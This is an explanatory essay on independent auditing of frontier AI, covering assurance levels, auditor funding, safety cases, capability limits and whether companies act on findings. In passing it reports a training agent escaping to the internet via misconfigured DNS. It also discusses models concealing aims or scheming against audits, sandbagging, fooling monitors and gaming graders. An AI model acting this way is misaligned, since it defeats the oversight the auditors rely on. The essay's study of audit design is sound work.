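AAL-2 auditors repeat some of the company's own tests, read its decision records and ask staff what happens in practice. They can find sloppy work and cherry-picked results. They would catch the manager if the research model happened to be in their sample, but they assume that the sample is typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. Their report might say that they reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its own rules for this release.

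At AAL-3, auditors watch major decisions as the company makes them, so they would probably notice a model in use without approval. They could also report that the company had carried out no secret training run above an agreed size. To fool them, the company would have to do something elaborate, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment. AAL-4, which has been suggested for checking an agreement between the United States and China, should catch even that. Auditors could then conclude that the company had kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat, though they could still miss a method of cheating that nobody had thought of.

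Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, but guess that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment begins soon. Apollo's four months at OpenAI would be long enough for AAL-2, but Transluce's six weeks probably wouldn't. Accenture's evaluations of Anthropic couldn't count as AAL-3, however good they were, because Anthropic pays for them.

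### What access can't teach

Many of the obstacles to the top two levels concern access. The auditors have to know that the company has shown them everything, and someone can carry a model out of a data centre on a device as small as a USB stick. One remedy, which doesn't require the auditors to understand the models, is to account for how the company used its computing power. If it ran 10,000 chips for 30 days, it used 300,000 chip-days. If it can explain only 285,000 of them, the other 15,000 would be enough to run 1,000 chips for 15 days, and the auditors should ask what the company used them for.

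Companies also want to keep their secrets. A *zero-knowledge proof* could help, since it lets a company prove a statement about private data without revealing the data, but the method is still too slow for large models. Speeding it up is a hard engineering problem that more money and time might solve, and auditors don't have to match the model's ability in the meantime.

A lack of skill is harder to overcome with money than other obstacles are. Even at AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues accept that the best methods of aligning models may have unknown weaknesses, and they assume that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent. An AAL-4 auditor could truthfully certify that a company had concealed nothing even if the model had concealed something from both of them. In January, eleven months ago, they thought it would be at least a few months before AI systems could scheme in very sophisticated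 ways to undermine an audit.

Giving auditors more access to the models can sometimes make up for a gap in skill, as it did in AISI's exercise on sandbagging, where training the models revealed more than questioning them.

### Who chooses the auditor, and who inspects it

Auditors in Gujarat reported pollution much more truthfully when they were assigned to factories and paid from a central pool. For AI, Brundage and colleagues suggest that the money for audits could come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers or a levy on the industry. They don't pick one, because there is little evidence on which works best, but they want progress by the end of 2026. A levy of only 0.1% on a company with revenue of $10 billion would raise $10 million a year, which they estimate would cover an AAL-3 audit.

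A common fund would also remove a problem caused by the small number of frontier AI companies. Other professions often consider an auditor's independence threatened if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An AI auditor with six equally large frontier clients would get 16.7% from each, so it would exceed the limit even if it audited most of the industry. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* adds that many assessors are small, which puts them at particular risk of depending on the companies they evaluate.

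These changes would fix leniency, but not a lack of skill. The auditors in Gujarat already knew how to measure smoke, whereas a firm that won an AI audit by lottery might not know how to test for hidden aims. If only three firms could do the work, adding ten others to the lottery would make the audits more independent but less reliable, so someone has to find out which firms are competent before the draw.

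An overseer could check auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit body modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. It could pay more than the civil service, and many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing. Research on the PCAOB suggests that inspections make auditors work harder. Brundage and colleagues' best idea for inspecting AI audits is to give a second auditor the same access and have it repeat the work, which would expose skipped tests and careless reading.

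Another suggestion is to measure how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. This would help spot erratic firms, but two auditors who learned the same methods could agree perfectly and both be wrong.

An overseer could measure a firm's skill more directly by giving it models with planted faults. Suppose it sends the firm 20 models, ten of them with hidden aims, and the firm finds three of the ten. The firm's detection rate is about 30%, but with so few models the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Planted faults are probably easier to find than natural ones, so a good score would be weak evidence that the firm can find hidden aims in the strongest models, but a poor score would be a good reason to stop it from certifying that a model has none. The overseer would need people who can build such models, and most of them already work for the developers or the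 auditors.

### Opinions that expire or admit a gap

An AAL-1 audit of a system that changes every two weeks could be out of date before anyone reads it. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse or drop to a lower grade when one of them changes. Auditors might review a company's safety culture once or twice a year, review major releases as they happen, and use software to monitor settings that change daily. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) asked auditors to take a simpler first step and disclose which version they examined, along with their methods and assumptions.

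Suppose an auditor certifies an agent that can read a hospital's calendar, and the hospital later lets it send email. The model is the same, but an attacker who tricks it can now get patients' data out. Software can flag the new permission immediately. Deciding whether a change is big enough to cancel a certificate takes more judgement, and there is reportedly no consensus yet on how big is big enough.

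Some certificates should also expire even if the system hasn't changed. Claude's attack on HAWK left the signature scheme unchanged but gave people less reason to trust it. A certificate based on testers' failure to get a model to do something should lapse when somebody finds a better way to bring out models' abilities.

Auditors can also say what they were unable to judge. Under the AAL proposal, they would list in their report whatever they left out and why, including any refusal of access. If the company had no good reason to refuse, they should count the refusal against it. Auditors should report gaps in their own ability just as prominently. They might write, for example, "We could not judge whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, because we know of no reliable method." Adding this takes almost no effort, and it would stop readers from assuming that the auditors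 had checked and approved whatever the report doesn't mention. Companies would prefer a report without that sentence, so a standard would probably have to require it.

This only works for gaps that the auditor knows about. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, offers some help with gaps the auditor doesn't know about. It asks companies to host several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements with each other or with the company's employees. An auditor who found no problem would then at least learn that someone else had found one.

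### What lawsuits and insurance would add

If people harmed by a faulty AI could sue the firm that certified it, the firm would have a strong reason to be careful, but it might also refuse the job. A firm that charged $500,000 for an audit and saw a one in a thousand chance of having to pay $1 billion in damages would have an expected loss of $1 million, twice its fee. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors would turn down the riskiest systems for this reason, and that a company might sue over an honest report that hurt its share price.

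One proposal would protect auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, as long as victims still have somebody to sue. That seems fair to the auditors. But if best practice can't detect a hidden aim, an auditor who follows it and misses one would owe nothing. Liability can therefore discourage carelessness, as in the Wirecard and Carillion audits, but it can't help an auditor find a fault that the whole profession would miss.

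Insurers are attractive as the paying client because they have a direct interest in accurate audits. Brundage and colleagues think insurance suits everyday risks, such as an agent that makes costly mistakes, better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Some insurers have started to exclude all harm from AI. Brundage and colleagues want governments to rule quickly on those exclusions, and to insist on explicit cover when they buy from frontier companies. Otherwise a business may find out only after an accident that no insurance covers the harm.

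### Making the developer argue its case

In an ordinary audit, the examiner looks for faults. With a *safety case*, the developer must first argue that the system is safe, and the examiner then challenges the argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four parts: the objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold.

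In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, describes how the company protects a model at each stage from training to release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage.

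An examiner could set out what OpenAI says about training as a simple safety case:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Objective | A model in training does no harm outside OpenAI's systems |
| Argument | It can't reach the internet, and if it does, monitoring notices and stops the job |
| Evidence | OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds |
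| Scope | Training and research only, because models that staff use in their work can reach the internet and OpenAI's source code |

The 35 seconds are counted from when a person or system orders a halt, so they exclude the time taken to detect a problem and decide to stop. On 20 September, an agent in training used a misconfigured DNS service, which looks up internet addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person started investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI has since added two further barriers, and its monitoring now stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet. An examiner who knew nothing about machine learning could have found the slow step by reading the timeline, and could then have asked how long detection would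 take if a model concealed its activity.

Other attacks on the argument take more skill. Suppose a safety case relies on three safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But if any model clever enough to escape its container can also fool the monitor, those two safeguards fail together, and the figure rises to one in a hundred. The examiner has to know enough about models to suspect this. They also have to judge how far the results of an escape test on today's strongest model apply to future models.

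Examining a more capable system takes more skill. *Safety cases for frontier AI* says the developer of a weaker system can argue that the system isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, but the developer of a much more dangerous one has to argue that its safeguards work or that it won't use its abilities to do catastrophic harm. OpenAI can no longer argue that GPT-6.2 Astra is incapable of causing a catastrophe by hacking. Arguing that a model won't use its abilities this way depends on the model's aims, which examiners find hardest to judge.

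Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the main dangers and left many hazards unresolved. An outside adviser, QinetiQ, had approved it anyway. The review blamed, among other things, a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. QinetiQ had plenty of engineers who could have found the problems, so what was lacking in this case was effort rather than skill.

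Even so, safety cases seem the most promising of these changes when the examiner is less skilled than the developer. A safety case is a written argument, and someone who couldn't have built it can often find its weak step. The examiner is then likely to know why they can't accept a claim, rather than just finding nothing.

### Limits on the system

The gap between auditor and AI would also stop growing if the AI stopped improving for a while. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human abilities. A company could exceed each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. The limits would rise as people became more confident in safety and more capable themselves (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). OpenAI wants the first check to test how well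 people can monitor a model, but hasn't settled the threshold or how a company would pass.

Shared limits would help because a company that slows down alone can lose ground to its rivals. They would also give auditors time to develop better tests before the next model. But the proposal still needs skilled auditors, because somebody has to decide whether the safeguards are adequate.

OpenAI suggests using *perplexity*, alongside other tests, to tell when a model has reached a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then:

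perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If a model assigns three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice between four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better predictions. The measure is appealing for an auditor, who can calculate it without judging the quality of the model's answers.

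On 4 December, Anthropic published a response by Jared Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan gave Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

These are strong objections. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting the next word of an essay, so a company that had reached the limit could use it to keep making its model more capable. The limit would also be easy to game, because the company would want a bad score and could easily make a model predict text slightly worse. Models have learned to please their graders during reinforcement learning, so a limit based on perplexity alone could leave auditors with models that are harder to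 judge than the ones it prevented. Tests of specific abilities, such as AISI's hacking tests, would be a better guide, but examiners need more skill to design them and models could deliberately fail them.

### Whether companies act on what auditors find

Better audits achieve little if companies ignore them. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, looked for public evidence of what happened after outsiders reported a problem. It covered 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and counted 179 findings that met its criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86%, it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. It also found effects on policy for 40 of 211 adverse findings, but only one involved binding action.

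The study probably makes companies look worse than they are, because a company can fix a fault quietly or in its next model without crediting anyone. But a customer can't rely on a repair that nobody has confirmed. If auditors found half of all serious faults and companies documented a proper response to 14% of those, only 7% of all serious faults would have a repair that outsiders could check. Doubling the auditors' detection rate would raise that to 14%, while getting companies to document a proper response to every finding would raise it to 50%.

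The study recommends formal rules for how companies respond to findings and how someone verifies the fixes, as in the food and drug industries. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, similarly calls for clear ways to escalate problems, continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every three months. An examiner can check whether a company has responded to a finding even if the examiner is far less capable than the company's model.

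A badly designed scheme could still do harm. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that one might overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is New York's law on hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The AALs could do similar harm if governments gave companies legal protection in return for an AAL-1 audit, and Brundage and colleagues warn against granting broad legal shields in exchange for shallow audits.

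### Too few people, and too little trust in them

All these changes need people, and Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred worked full-time on outside evaluations of frontier AI at the end of 2025. Apollo had 15 to 20 staff then, so its six people at OpenAI would have been about a third of the organisation. If each of the six companies in the White House accord hosted four teams of that size, the teams would need 144 people, not counting those needed to staff an overseer or write standards.

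The paper suggests training academics to work on audits, since many already have the technical skills and could use the income. It also proposes a compromise for people who recently left a frontier company. They couldn't lead an audit, but could work on a narrow technical question under someone without those ties. This would bring in knowledge that the auditors lack, and the lead auditor would at least know which answers came from a former insider.

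Some of the existing specialists also face political attacks. Curi reports that critics have singled out people at METR and elsewhere for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of whose members worry about disasters caused by AI. Assurance is only useful if people rely on it, so a skilled evaluator whom the government distrusts may not be able to reassure anyone, even though these ties don't make METR's measurements wrong. Publishing methods would help, as would hiring evaluators with different outlooks to examine the same company.

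A White House official told Curi that the companies have the most expertise and should agree among themselves on what they want. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models, though some people consider this unlikely because the competition is so fierce. The idea has merit because rivals are the only outsiders whose skill comes close to the developer's. OpenAI and Anthropic had already assessed each other's systems by the end of 2025. A rival has a reason to exaggerate a fault, but a third party can often check the claim by trying to reproduce the fault. A clean report from a rival would be less trustworthy, since two companies that expected to examine each other every year might both be lenient.
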